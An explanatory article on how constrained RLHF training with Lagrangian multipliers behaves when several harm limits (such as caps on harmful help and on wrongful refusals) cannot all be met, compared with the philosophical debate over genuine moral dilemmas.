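# Harm limits that cannot all be met in language model training, and the debate over moral dilemmas

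## Background: harm limits in training and conflicts of duty

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces another, the response. Its developers usually want the responses to be helpful. They also want certain harms to stay rare, such as instructions for violence, or refusals to people who have a good reason to ask. Constrained training is one way to pursue both aims. The developer sets a numerical limit on each kind of harm, and the training procedure searches for the most helpful model that stays within all the limits. Sometimes no model can meet all the limits, even though each can be met on its own.

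Moral philosophers debate a similar problem, in which a person ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Some think she does wrong whatever she does. Others think that one of the duties was only apparent, or that the stronger duty overrides the weaker. Whether the similarity goes beyond this outline depends on the details of both problems, and the training problem needs more explanation.

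### Training from human preferences

In mathematical terms a language model is a policy, written $\pi$: a rule that gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y|x)$. Training changes those probabilities. To find out in which direction to change them, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give every response a number $r(x,y)$ that fits the answers. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

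$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r_A - r_B)\big)}$$

If responses A and B have equal rewards, people are equally likely to pick either. If A's reward is higher by 1, people pick A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

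A reward model is only a rough copy of human judgment, and it is least reliable on text unlike anything the annotators saw. A policy that chases reward without restraint tends to drift towards such text. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response the new policy writes, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the response is under the new policy than under the old one, then average. The result is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The quantity to maximise is

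$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and over the policy's responses, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it began.

### One limit

Nothing in $F$ refers to harm. In early RLHF, annotators gave one overall preference, so they had to settle the trade-off between helpfulness and harm as they compared responses. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two judgments. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The response that complies is more helpful and the one that refuses is more harmless, and an annotator can record both judgments without deciding which matters more. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, which scores how harmful each response is, on the harmlessness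 rankings.

Comparisons alone cannot establish how much harm is too much, because adding 10 to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so a limit needs a fixed zero. Dai and colleagues set one by also asking annotators whether each response was safe, and training the cost model to score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below. They first required every response to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable offset to tighten or loosen the limit. The published equations omit the KL penalty, but the method uses one, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out, and later restatements such as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) include it in the objective.

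Safe RLHF has one reward, one cost and one limit. Annotators checked each response for 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe only if it was harmless in all 14. The cost model was given only this overall verdict. Some policy can nearly always meet a single limit like this, because a model that refuses every request is useless but does very little harm of this kind.

### Several limits

The general version has a separate cost $c_i(x,y)$ for each kind of harm $i$. Write $J_i(\pi)$ for the average of that cost under policy $\pi$ and $d_i$ for its limit. The problem is then

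$$\max_{\pi}\; F(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \le d_i \;\text{ for every harm } i$$

A training procedure can follow a score much more easily than it can obey a rule, and the standard trick, due to Lagrange, turns the rules into part of the score. Each limit gets a multiplier $\lambda_i$, a weight of zero or more, and the policy maximises

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = F(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(J_i(\pi) - d_i\big)$$

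The bracketed term is the violation, the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit. The policy receives a penalty of $\lambda_i$ per unit of violation when this term is positive, and a small bonus when it is negative.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give the exact solution for fixed multipliers. They write constraints as rewards that must stay above zero; with the sign turned round for costs, the best policy is

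$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big((r(x,y) - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i(x,y))/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula shows what a multiplier does to behaviour. Take two responses that are alike except that one has a cost higher by 1. With $\beta = 1$ and a multiplier of 2, training cuts the costlier response to about 14% of its former likelihood relative to the other. With a multiplier of 5 the figure is under 1%. A real neural network can only approximate this policy, and it does so through many small updates.

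Nobody knows the right multipliers in advance, so the procedure adjusts them as it goes. After each change to the policy it estimates every $J_i$ and sets

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta_i\,(J_i - d_i)\big)$$

Here $\eta_i$ is a step size that controls how fast the multiplier changes, and the maximum with zero keeps the multiplier from becoming negative, which would reward harm. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is within it. Han (2026) used this rule in *Safety as a Budget* with a step size of 0.5 and limits of 10%. With these settings, a measured harm rate of 30% adds 0.1 to the multiplier at each step, and a rate of 4% subtracts 0.03. Han also capped the multipliers at 10, which only matters if one of them does not settle.

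When training goes well, the policy and the multipliers converge together. The multiplier on a binding limit settles at the weight that holds the cost at that limit, and the multiplier on a limit the policy easily meets falls to zero.

### Slater's condition

Proofs that this procedure works almost always assume Slater's condition, which says that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, meaning there is a policy $\bar\pi$ and a number $\xi > 0$ such that $J_i(\bar\pi) \le d_i - \xi$ for every $i$. Li and colleagues make this assumption and call it standard for analyzing such methods. When the search is over all possible policies, the condition guarantees a saddle point, which is a policy and a set of multipliers such that each is optimal for its side of the problem when the other is held fixed. A proof that training converges to a saddle point requires that one exist.

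The condition also limits how large the multipliers can get, and a short calculation shows why. Let $F^*$ be the best value of $F$ that any policy within the limits achieves, and let $\lambda^*$ be the multipliers at the saddle point. With those multipliers in force no policy scores above $F^*$ on the Lagrangian. But $\bar\pi$ earns a credit of at least $\xi$ on every limit, so it scores at least $F(\bar\pi) + \xi \sum_i \lambda_i^*$. Therefore

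$$\sum_i \lambda_i^* \;\le\; \frac{F^* - F(\bar\pi)}{\xi}$$

Suppose the roomy policy is 2 points worse than the best one and leaves 0.1 to spare on each limit. The multipliers then sum to at most 20, or at most 200 if the policy leaves only 0.01 to spare. As this margin shrinks to zero, the bound disappears, and once no policy meets all the limits, the multipliers can grow indefinitely.

Even when Slater's condition holds, training may not settle. Li and colleagues point out that the usual updates to the policy and multipliers can circle the saddle point without reaching it, even in very simple problems, so that only the average over the whole run converges. Oscillating multipliers are therefore weak evidence that the limits conflict. Li and colleagues' method corrects each step with a forecast of the next. The guarantees are also cleanest for the set of all possible policies, but a neural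 network can express only some of them.

### Separate limits in practice

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) describes, in its survey of related work, two ways researchers have extended the Safe RLHF problem, one to several costs and one to categories of unsafe content.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, took the first route, maximising a main reward subject to constraints on several secondary qualities. Li, Ju and Shroff describe the method as training the policy almost to its optimum for one fixed set of multipliers before changing any of them. This reduces interference between policy and multiplier updates but takes a lot of computation, because every change to the multipliers requires another long round of training.

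Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-DPO*, took the second. They object that single-cost methods yield a model which "looks safe on average" but remains comparatively unsafe in a few categories of harm. Cat-DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model, and requires a safety margin between them. Each category has its own margin, which tightens while the model still gives unsafe responses in that category and relaxes once it has caught up. The margin responds to the same signal as a multiplier but is a different device. The method narrowed the gap between the best and worst categories across two base models. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) released data that could be used for this kind of training, with 265,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity.

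Even when harm is split by category, each limit applies to an average within its category. Hounie and colleagues instead gave every training example its own limit and multiplier. In their safety experiment, the average loss on the worst 5% of test examples was 0.31 with a limit on the average and 0.09 with limits on each example. A limit on an average permits bad individual responses as long as enough good ones offset them. This matters for the comparison with duties because kindness to others doesn't usually make up for breaking a promise to one person.

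Han's study is the closest of these to the problem of conflict, because meeting one of its two limits can make the other harder to meet. One caps the rate at which a model that reads images and text gives real help with harmful requests, and the other caps the rate at which it refuses legitimate ones. A model that refuses everything meets the first limit but violates the second. Han found that both limits could be met together, but only after recalibrating the scoring model that measured refusals. It had overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so a limit of 10% on the measured rate required a true rate of minus 6%, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier climbed to between 1.5 and 3.0, although an independent judge put actual over-refusal at about 2%. After the recalibration, the multiplier stayed near zero, and the rate of harmful help on test prompts was 4.8%, compared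 with 8.9% under ordinary training without limits.

A miscalibrated scorer can make limits impossible to meet, but limits can also conflict when every measurement is accurate. Suppose a nurse and a poisoner type the same question about lethal doses, word for word, and the model answers with probability $p$. The rate of harmful help among poisoners is then $p$, and the rate of wrongful refusal among nurses is $1-p$. If this were the only prompt, a limit of 10% on each rate would require $p \le 0.1$ and $p \ge 0.9$. The model could easily meet either limit alone, but not both. Better training would not help, because nothing in the prompt distinguishes the nurse from the poisoner.

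The example also shows that limits are likely to conflict when at least one of them covers the harm of failing to help. If every limit covered only harmful content, a model could meet them all by staying silent.

### Genuine moral dilemmas

Philosophers use "dilemma" more narrowly than ordinary speakers, who apply it to any hard choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the usual definition, in which an agent ought to do each of two actions, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. The last condition separates a genuine dilemma from a mere conflict, and most of the dispute is about whether any case meets it.

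Plato's *Republic* contains the standard example of a conflict of duties that falls short of a moral dilemma. Cephalus defines justice as telling the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates replies with the case of a friend who has lent you a weapon, has since lost his mind, and now wants it back. You have a duty to return what you borrowed and a duty to protect people from harm, and you cannot fulfil both today. But few readers feel torn. The duty to return the weapon is real, but protecting people matters more and overrides it, and you can return the weapon when the friend recovers.

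This treatment does not work for a case in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that one of her two children may live and that she must choose which. If she declines to choose, both will die. She can save either child and has the same reason to save each. Ranking her duties doesn't help, because the same duty, to protect her child, applies to both children and cannot override itself.

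Being unsure what to do is different from facing a genuine dilemma. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who could stay with his mother, for whom he was the only consolation, or leave to fight the Germans. His obligations may be equally weighty, or he may just be unable to tell whether his fighting would make any difference, and one obligation would plainly win if he knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that not knowing which of two duties prevails does not show that neither does. If genuine dilemmas exist, they come from the duties themselves and would remain even for an agent who knew everything.

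A similar confusion arises in training. When a run ends with a limit exceeded, there may be no policy that meets all the limits, but the optimiser may also have failed to find one that does, or, as in Han's case, the scores may have been wrong. Only the first possibility is joint infeasibility, and showing it requires an argument about every available policy, like the one about the nurse and the poisoner.

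Given that argument, two parts of the definition apply fairly easily, because some policy meets each limit but no policy meets them all. The other two parts do not follow from the mathematics. A limit is a number that a developer chose, and infeasibility does not establish whether that number expresses anything a developer or a model *ought* to do, or whether one limit should give way to another. The Lagrangian puts a weight on each violation, but the update rule sets those weights by how long and how far the policy has exceeded each limit, not by how much the harm matters.

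A jointly infeasible set of harm limits might be a genuine dilemma, if the limits state real duties and none of them is overridden. It might instead be a mistake by the people who wrote the limits, who should then write better ones. Or it might be an unfinished weighing problem, in which someone still has to decide how many nurses a model may refuse to help in order to stop one poisoner.

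## What training does when the limits cannot all be met

Suppose a language model knows someone's home address, and a user says the person is in danger and asks for the address to warn them. Disclosing it would reveal personal information without that person's consent, and Dai and colleagues list privacy violation among their 14 categories of harm. But if the model withholds the address, the warning may never arrive. None of the categories covers this second harm, though a developer worried about unhelpful refusals could also set a limit on it.

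In a simplified example, the model either discloses the address, with probability $p$, or withholds it. Disclosure has a privacy harm of 1 and a failure-to-warn harm of 0, and withholding has the reverse. The average privacy harm is therefore $p$, and the average failure-to-warn harm is $1-p$. The developer limits each average to 0.3 for requests of this kind.

As with the nurse and the poisoner, the model can meet either limit alone but not both: one requires $p \le 0.3$ and the other $p \ge 0.7$. The two violations are

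$$v_1 = p - 0.3, \qquad v_2 = (1-p) - 0.3 = 0.7 - p$$

and they always sum to 0.4. A change in $p$ can shift the excess from one limit to the other, but it cannot shrink the total.

### The policy for fixed multipliers

Let $\lambda_1$ be the multiplier on the privacy limit and $\lambda_2$ the one on the failure-to-warn limit. The exact solution that Li and colleagues give for fixed multipliers contains only two probabilities here, and dividing one by the other removes the term $Z(x)$:

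$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{disclose})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{withhold})}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{disclose}} - r_{\text{withhold}} - \lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c - \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}{\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of disclosure, which is zero at $p = 0.5$ and rises with $p$. The constant $c$ covers everything unrelated to the limits, namely how readily the starting model disclosed such addresses and how much more reward disclosure earns. Li and colleagues assume that the starting model gives every response at least a small probability, which keeps $c$ finite. If the starting model gave disclosure zero probability, no multiplier could raise it.

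Only the difference between the multipliers affects the policy, because the model has to either disclose or withhold, and equal penalties on the two cancel out. Multipliers of 3 and 1 produce the same policy as multipliers of 203 and 201.

### How the multipliers grow

This numerical example uses $\beta = 1$, a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 for both multipliers, a starting model that discloses half the time, and a reward 2 points higher for disclosure. Then $c = 2$, and without limits the trained model would disclose 88% of the time. Both multipliers start at zero, and after each update the policy moves all the way to its new optimum.

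| Updates | $p$ | Privacy multiplier $\lambda_1$ | Failure-to-warn multiplier $\lambda_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.69 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 21.1 | 19.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 201.1 | 199.1 |

At first the policy exceeds only the privacy limit, so only $\lambda_1$ rises. After about two dozen updates, $p$ falls below 0.7, the policy exceeds both limits, and both multipliers rise. From then on, their sum grows by $\eta(v_1 + v_2) = 0.4\eta$ per update, which is 0.04 here. This growth never stops, because $v_1 + v_2$ does not depend on $p$.

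Their difference changes by $\eta(v_1 - v_2) = \eta(2p - 1)$ per update. When $p$ is above 0.5 the difference rises, which lowers $p$, and when $p$ is below 0.5 the difference falls, which raises $p$. So the policy comes to rest at $p = 0.5$, where it exceeds each limit by 0.2. Someone who watched only the model's behaviour would think that training had converged. (This needs a small enough step. If $\eta$ is more than $4\beta$, $p$ overshoots and keeps swinging around 0.5, although its average over many updates is still 0.5.)

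The growth is harmless in this example only because every response has a total cost of exactly 1. Real responses differ in small ways, and cost models score them imperfectly. Suppose two wordings of the same refusal differ by 0.01 in their privacy scores, only because of noise in the cost model. With $\lambda_1$ at 200, that difference multiplies the probability of one wording relative to the other by about seven, a larger effect than a full point of reward has. Over a long run, large multipliers would let scoring errors determine choices that should depend on the reward.

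### Which limit gives way

The reward also doesn't affect how often the model ends up disclosing. If disclosure earned 5 more points than withholding instead of 2, the gap between the multipliers would settle at 5 rather than 2, but $p$ would still settle at 0.5. The reward does affect the path training takes to that point.

Training behaves very differently in the ordinary case, where both limits can be met. Suppose the developer had set both limits at 0.6, so that any $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6 meets them. With $c = 2$, training settles at $p = 0.6$, with $\lambda_1$ at about 1.6 and $\lambda_2$ at zero. With $c = -2$, it settles at $p = 0.4$. The limits fix the range of $p$, and the reward determines where in that range training settles. Slater's condition holds because $p = 0.5$ leaves 0.1 to spare on each limit. That policy scores 0.18 less than the best policy within the limits, so the multipliers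 can sum to no more than 1.8.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove this kind of bound for sequential decision problems with one constraint. They call Slater's condition mild in practice because people usually know of some policy that satisfies the constraint comfortably. That is reasonable for one constraint. They add, correctly, that their guarantees extend readily to several constraints, but their reason for calling the condition mild does not. In the address example, everybody knows one policy that comfortably meets the privacy limit and another that comfortably meets the failure-to-warn limit, but the condition still fails because no single policy comfortably meets both.

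If the reward does not determine $p$, something else must. The policy comes to rest when the difference between the multipliers stops changing, and with separate step sizes that happens when

$$\eta_1 v_1 = \eta_2 v_2$$

A limit whose multiplier learns faster therefore ends up with a smaller violation. If the privacy multiplier learns twice as fast, $p$ settles near 0.43 and the violations are 0.13 and 0.27. Other technical choices have similar effects:

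| Choice | $p$ | Privacy violation | Failure-to-warn violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal step sizes | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Privacy multiplier learns twice as fast | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Privacy multiplier learns ten times as fast | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Privacy cost and its limit in units half as large | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Failure-to-warn limit entered twice | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The violations are all in the original units. Doubling both the scores and the limit, so that a score of 1 with a limit of 0.3 becomes a score of 2 with a limit of 0.6, leaves the requirement unchanged but alters training. The measured violation doubles, so the multiplier grows twice as fast, and each unit of the multiplier penalises disclosure twice as heavily. Together, these changes have the same effect as making the step size four times as large. A developer could easily create the situation in the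 last row by accident, by splitting one kind of harm into two categories that nearly always occur together.

Engineers mostly choose step sizes to keep training stable, and units for convenience. When some policy meets all the limits with room to spare, these choices mainly affect how quickly and smoothly training reaches a solution. When no policy meets them all, the choices determine how many people the model fails to warn and how many addresses it reveals. Developers could consider how serious each harm is when setting the step sizes, but nothing in the method prompts them to.

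### A certificate of infeasibility

In the address example anyone can see that the limits conflict. With many kinds of harm and many prompts this is harder, and the general tool is a certificate of infeasibility: a set of weights $w_i \ge 0$ and a number $\gamma > 0$ such that every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(J_i(\pi) - d_i\big) \;\ge\; \gamma$$

A policy that met all the limits would make every term on the left zero or negative, so no such policy exists. In the address example, weights of 1 and 1 work, with $\gamma = 0.4$.

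A certificate also explains why the multipliers run away. Write $D(\lambda)$ for the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy achieves when the multipliers are $\lambda$. This function is called the dual objective. A policy within all the limits pays no penalty, so its own score $F(\pi)$ is at most $D(\lambda)$. Whatever the multipliers are, then, $D(\lambda)$ is a ceiling on what policies within the limits can score, and the multiplier updates lower that ceiling in search of the tightest one. Now add $t$ times the certificate's weights to the multipliers. For every policy,

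$$L(\pi, \lambda + t w) = L(\pi,\lambda) - t\sum_i w_i\big(J_i(\pi) - d_i\big) \;\le\; L(\pi,\lambda) - \gamma t$$

and hence $D(\lambda + tw) \le D(\lambda) - \gamma t$. The ceiling sinks for ever as $t$ grows. A certificate is thus a direction in which the dual objective has no lower bound, and the multipliers drift off in such a direction because the updates are built to go downhill. In the example, raising both multipliers by $t$ lowers the dual objective by exactly $0.4t$.

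Conversely, if the limits cannot all be met, a certificate exists, at least when the number of possible responses is finite. Each policy is a point on a graph, with its privacy harm on one axis and its failure-to-warn harm on the other. The achievable points form the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the permitted points have both coordinates at or below 0.3. The two sets do not touch, so a straight line fits between them, and its slope gives the weights. With more responses, the achievable set becomes a polygon or its equivalent in more dimensions. It is always convex, meaning that it contains the line between any two of its points, because a developer can mix any two policies at random and get any average of their harms. A line or plane always fits between two convex sets that do not touch.

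Checking a proposed certificate is easier than finding one, because the weights are fixed and the check only has to find the lowest weighted harm any response can have for each prompt. Disclosing and withholding each have a total harm of 1, while the limits add up to 0.6, so no mix of the two can meet both limits. The check must cover every possible response. If the model could offer to pass the warning on itself, with a privacy harm of 0.1 and a failure-to-warn harm of 0.2, the total would be 0.3 and the certificate would fail. Always giving that response would meet both limits.

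Sakabe (2026), in *Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient for Unbounded Convex Functions Finds the Minimum-Norm Point*, explains why the violations are 0.2 each rather than, say, 0.1 and 0.3. The paper studies gradient descent, the method of repeatedly stepping downhill, on convex functions that have no lower bound. The position goes off to infinity, while the slope approaches the shortest vector among all the slopes the function can have. The position moves in the opposite direction to this vector at a constant speed. The vector is also a certificate that the function has no lower bound.

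The slope of the dual objective is the list of violations with the sign reversed. The possible lists are the pairs that sum to 0.4, and the shortest is (0.2, 0.2), so each multiplier grows by $0.2\eta$ per update. Sakabe's theorem does not include the rule that keeps multipliers from going below zero, but that rule has no effect here once both multipliers are positive. Unequal step sizes change how length is measured, so training minimises $\eta_1 v_1^2 + \eta_2 v_2^2$ instead of the sum of squares. Sakabe also proves that Yurii Nesterov's variant of gradient descent finds the same vector in fewer steps, so it could detect a conflict sooner.

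A conflict between limits takes longer to detect when it is small. Henrion (2025), in *Maximal entropy in the moment body*, minimises a closely related dual function to decide whether any distribution can produce a given list of averages. He uses it to certify that the averages are attainable with room to spare, just on the boundary, or out of reach. The calculation becomes harder as the list approaches the boundary, and training has the same difficulty. With limits of 0.49 in the address example, the violations sum to only 0.02. At a step size of 0.1, the sum of the multipliers therefore takes a thousand updates to grow by 2, which could easily be mistaken for slow convergence.

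### What a growing multiplier proves

Sometimes even a single limit cannot be met. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) starts with the example of a car that approaches an obstacle too fast. If the car can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second, it needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. With an obstacle 30 metres ahead, every policy leads to a collision. Ma and colleagues therefore give every situation its own safety limit and its own multiplier, which a neural network computes. They prove that the multiplier goes to infinity in any situation where no policy is safe.

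The proof is that in such a situation the cost exceeds the limit under every policy, so every update raises the multiplier. This does not quite show that the multiplier grows without bound, because ever smaller increases can add up to a finite total. The argument works if the violation always stays above some fixed positive amount, as in the address example.

The argument also needs a change before it covers jointly infeasible limits. A model can meet the privacy limit by staying silent, so the privacy violation is not positive under every policy, and $\lambda_1$ need not rise at every update. A certificate gives weights $w_i$ for which the weighted sum of violations, $\sum_i w_i v_i$, is at least $\gamma$ under every policy. Each update adds $\eta v_i$ to multiplier $i$, and the rule against negative multipliers can only add more. With equal step sizes, $\sum_i w_i\lambda_i$ therefore grows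 by at least $\eta\gamma$ per update. This holds for any sequence of policies, including those of a real neural network that follows the exact formula only loosely, so better optimisation of the policy cannot stop the growth.

Ma and colleagues also use the multiplier to measure how safe a situation is. Zero means the situation is comfortably safe, and a finite positive value means it is borderline. They treat any value above a set threshold as infinite, which means no policy is safe. They tested this on simulated robots that collect rewards among obstacles, with a threshold of 2. In one episode, moving blocks closed in on the robot and the multiplier rose above the threshold. The robot turned round and waited, and the multiplier fell once the blocks had moved away. In that task, the robot broke the safety limit in 3 of 100 test episodes, compared with between 52 and 73 for three methods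 that enforce the limit only on average, though all three collected more reward.

Waiting was sensible because there was only one kind of harm. As a single multiplier grows, its penalty outweighs the reward, and the policy becomes the safest one available. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) takes a similar approach in one of its planning methods. If no policy close to the current one satisfies the cost limit, the next update only reduces the cost, regardless of the reward. The address example has no safest policy to fall back on, because silence is safest for privacy but disclosure is safest for the person in danger.

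A multiplier can also grow without bound when some policy would meet the limits. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) constructs a one-step problem in which the learned cost predictor does not detect an unsafe action. The policy gets no signal about how to reduce the cost, so it stays unsafe while its multiplier diverges. Something similar could happen to a language model that initially discloses addresses once in a million requests. Training adjusts the probabilities of the responses it samples, so if none of them contains an address, nothing makes disclosure more likely. The failure-to-warn multiplier would then climb even if failure to warn were the only limit. Han's miscalibrated refusal scorer had a comparable effect, for a different reason.

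The same work proves that the average measured cost exceeds its limit by no more than the multiplier's average growth per update, divided by the step size. In the address run, each multiplier eventually grows by 0.02 per update with a step size of 0.1, which gives the violation of 0.2. If a multiplier levels off, or grows more slowly than linearly, the long-run average cost meets the limit. Steady growth shows only that the violation persists, and showing that it persists because the limits cannot all be met requires something like a certificate.

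### The smallest shift that restores feasibility

Some algorithms are designed to give useful information even when the constraints cannot all be met. Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study planning problems with a finite number of possible situations, where the effects of every action are known. Their method alternates between two simpler steps. The first finds a good policy near the current point without applying the constraints. The second finds the nearest point that satisfies the constraints, whether or not any policy can achieve it. The algorithm keeps a running total of the gap between the two results.

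If some policy satisfies the constraints, the gap closes and the total converges. If none does, the total diverges, and its change at each iteration approaches a fixed vector. That vector is the smallest shift of the constraints that would make them achievable, so a designer can use it to see which constraints to loosen and by how much. It also proves that no policy can satisfy the original constraints, because it defines a plane that separates what policies can achieve from what the constraints permit.

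In the address example, the smallest shift by straight-line distance raises both limits by 0.2, to 0.5. That distance is about 0.28, compared with 0.4 for raising one limit alone. If the increases are added up instead, the two options are equally large. The even split between privacy and warning therefore again depends on how the shift is measured, and a developer who adds slack on purpose has to decide how heavily to weigh an increase in each limit.

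In Grontas and colleagues' method, the policy does not diverge even though the running total does. When the constraints are linear, as harm limits are, the policy converges to the best one that the shifted constraints allow. The objective therefore still determines which policy training selects among those that come equally close to meeting the limits. In the address example, the objective has no effect because only $p = 0.5$ meets the shifted limits.

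Grontas and colleagues warn against declaring a problem infeasible as soon as the running total seems to be changing at a constant rate, because the rate can stall for many iterations before it reaches its final value. They instead check whether the policy has stopped changing while still breaking the constraints. The address run would meet this criterion after about a hundred updates. Meeting it would be weaker evidence of infeasibility for a neural network, because a policy can also stop changing when it is stuck.

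They tested the method on a grid of 25 by 25 cells with 45 obstacles. An agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the bottom right, and 5% of its moves go astray at random. One limit caps the risk of collision, and the other caps a travel penalty between 0 and 1. The penalty is 1 if the agent never arrives and 0.396 if it takes the quickest route without regard to obstacles. Some policies meet both limits when the travel limit is 0.9 and the collision limit is 0.001. Some still do when the collision limit is lowered to 0.0002, though the agent has to take a longer route.

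At a collision limit of 0.00002, no policy meets both limits. With the travel limit still at 0.9, the resulting policy mostly just avoids obstacles, and heads for the destination only if it happens to be nearby. When Grontas and colleagues tightened the travel limit to 0.6, the agent appeared to choose at random between travelling to the destination by a route that is not safe enough and wandering around a safe part of the grid without ever arriving.

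The second result shows that average costs can fall between what the two limits require even when no single journey's costs do. The policy with $p = 0.5$ is similar. It gives half of the users the address and the other half nothing, even if their requests are identical, rather than giving every user a partial warning.

### Normalised weights

Large multipliers also cause trouble for the software because they produce very large policy changes at each update. Many implementations therefore rescale the weights by dividing the entire Lagrangian by a positive number. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but it makes a conflict between limits harder to notice.

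Dai and colleagues divide the training loss by $1 + \lambda$. This gives the reward a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which sum to one. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* uses the same division in a standard baseline method, so the practice is also in use outside language models. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the weight on the cost levels off just below one, so on a graph it looks as if it has converged.

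In Safe RLHF the multiplier itself can grow much faster than in the address example. Dai and colleagues update its logarithm:

$$\ln \lambda \;\leftarrow\; \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,J_C$$

where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds its limit and $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier also appears on the right, so a larger $\lambda$ grows faster even in proportion to its size. With their later step size of 0.04, a starting value of 1 and a constant violation of 0.2, an uncapped multiplier would pass 100 after about 125 updates and exceed the largest number a computer normally stores within about ten more. The weight on the reward would by then be zero for all practical purposes.

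The KL penalty, which holds the policy near the starting model, would vanish in the same way if it belonged only to the reward. Dai and colleagues avoid this by attaching half of it to the reward and half to the cost, so its weight after the division is always $\beta/2$. As a side effect, even an infinite multiplier exerts only finite pressure. With their $\beta$ of 0.1, a cost higher by 1 can reduce a response's relative likelihood by a factor of at most about 500 million, which in practice is close to a ban.

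With several limits, normalisation also changes how the conflict appears. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained characters for video games under up to five limits at once. They compute the weight on limit $k$ from an adjustable number $z_k$ with the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares of one:

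$$\lambda_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\exp(a_0) + \sum_{j}\exp(z_j)}, \qquad \lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k$$

Here $a_0$ is a constant and $\lambda_0$ is the share left over for the reward. An experiment by Roy and colleagues supports normalising the weights. They required a character never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and after 7.5 million steps replaced this with a limit it could meet. When they used an ordinary multiplier, it grew throughout the impossible phase, the network that estimates future rewards and costs became unstable, and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when they used normalised weights.

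In the address example, suppose that $z_1$ and $z_2$ follow the same update rule as ordinary multipliers, with a step size of 0.1, and that the three shares start out equal. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ rise because the policy keeps exceeding both limits. The reward's share falls from a third to about 6% after 100 updates and 0.3% after 250. From then on, the two limits hold almost all the weight, so increasing one's share reduces the other's. If the starting model discloses half the time, each limit ends up with half the weight and $p$ settles at 0.5. All three shares are then nearly constant, so to see the problem a developer would have to look at $z_1$ and $z_2$, which are still rising, or at the violations.

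Roy and colleagues saw the reward lose its influence in a milder setting, where a policy could meet all the limits. Under five limits, their character learned to obey them all but stopped making progress towards its goal. They note that normalisation leaves the reward little or no influence until training finds a policy within the limits, which never happens when no such policy exists.

Their remedy was to make success at the task a limit of its own, requiring the character to reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and to use the weight on that limit as a weight on the reward too. This worked well for the game characters. When the limits cannot all be met, however, the remedy brings the reward's purpose back as one more limit that the policy cannot meet along with the others. If success in the address example means giving users what they ask for, a third limit would require disclosure in 99%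 of cases. Under the ordinary update rule with equal step sizes, $p$ would then settle at about 0.66 instead of 0.5.

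## The view that duties never truly conflict

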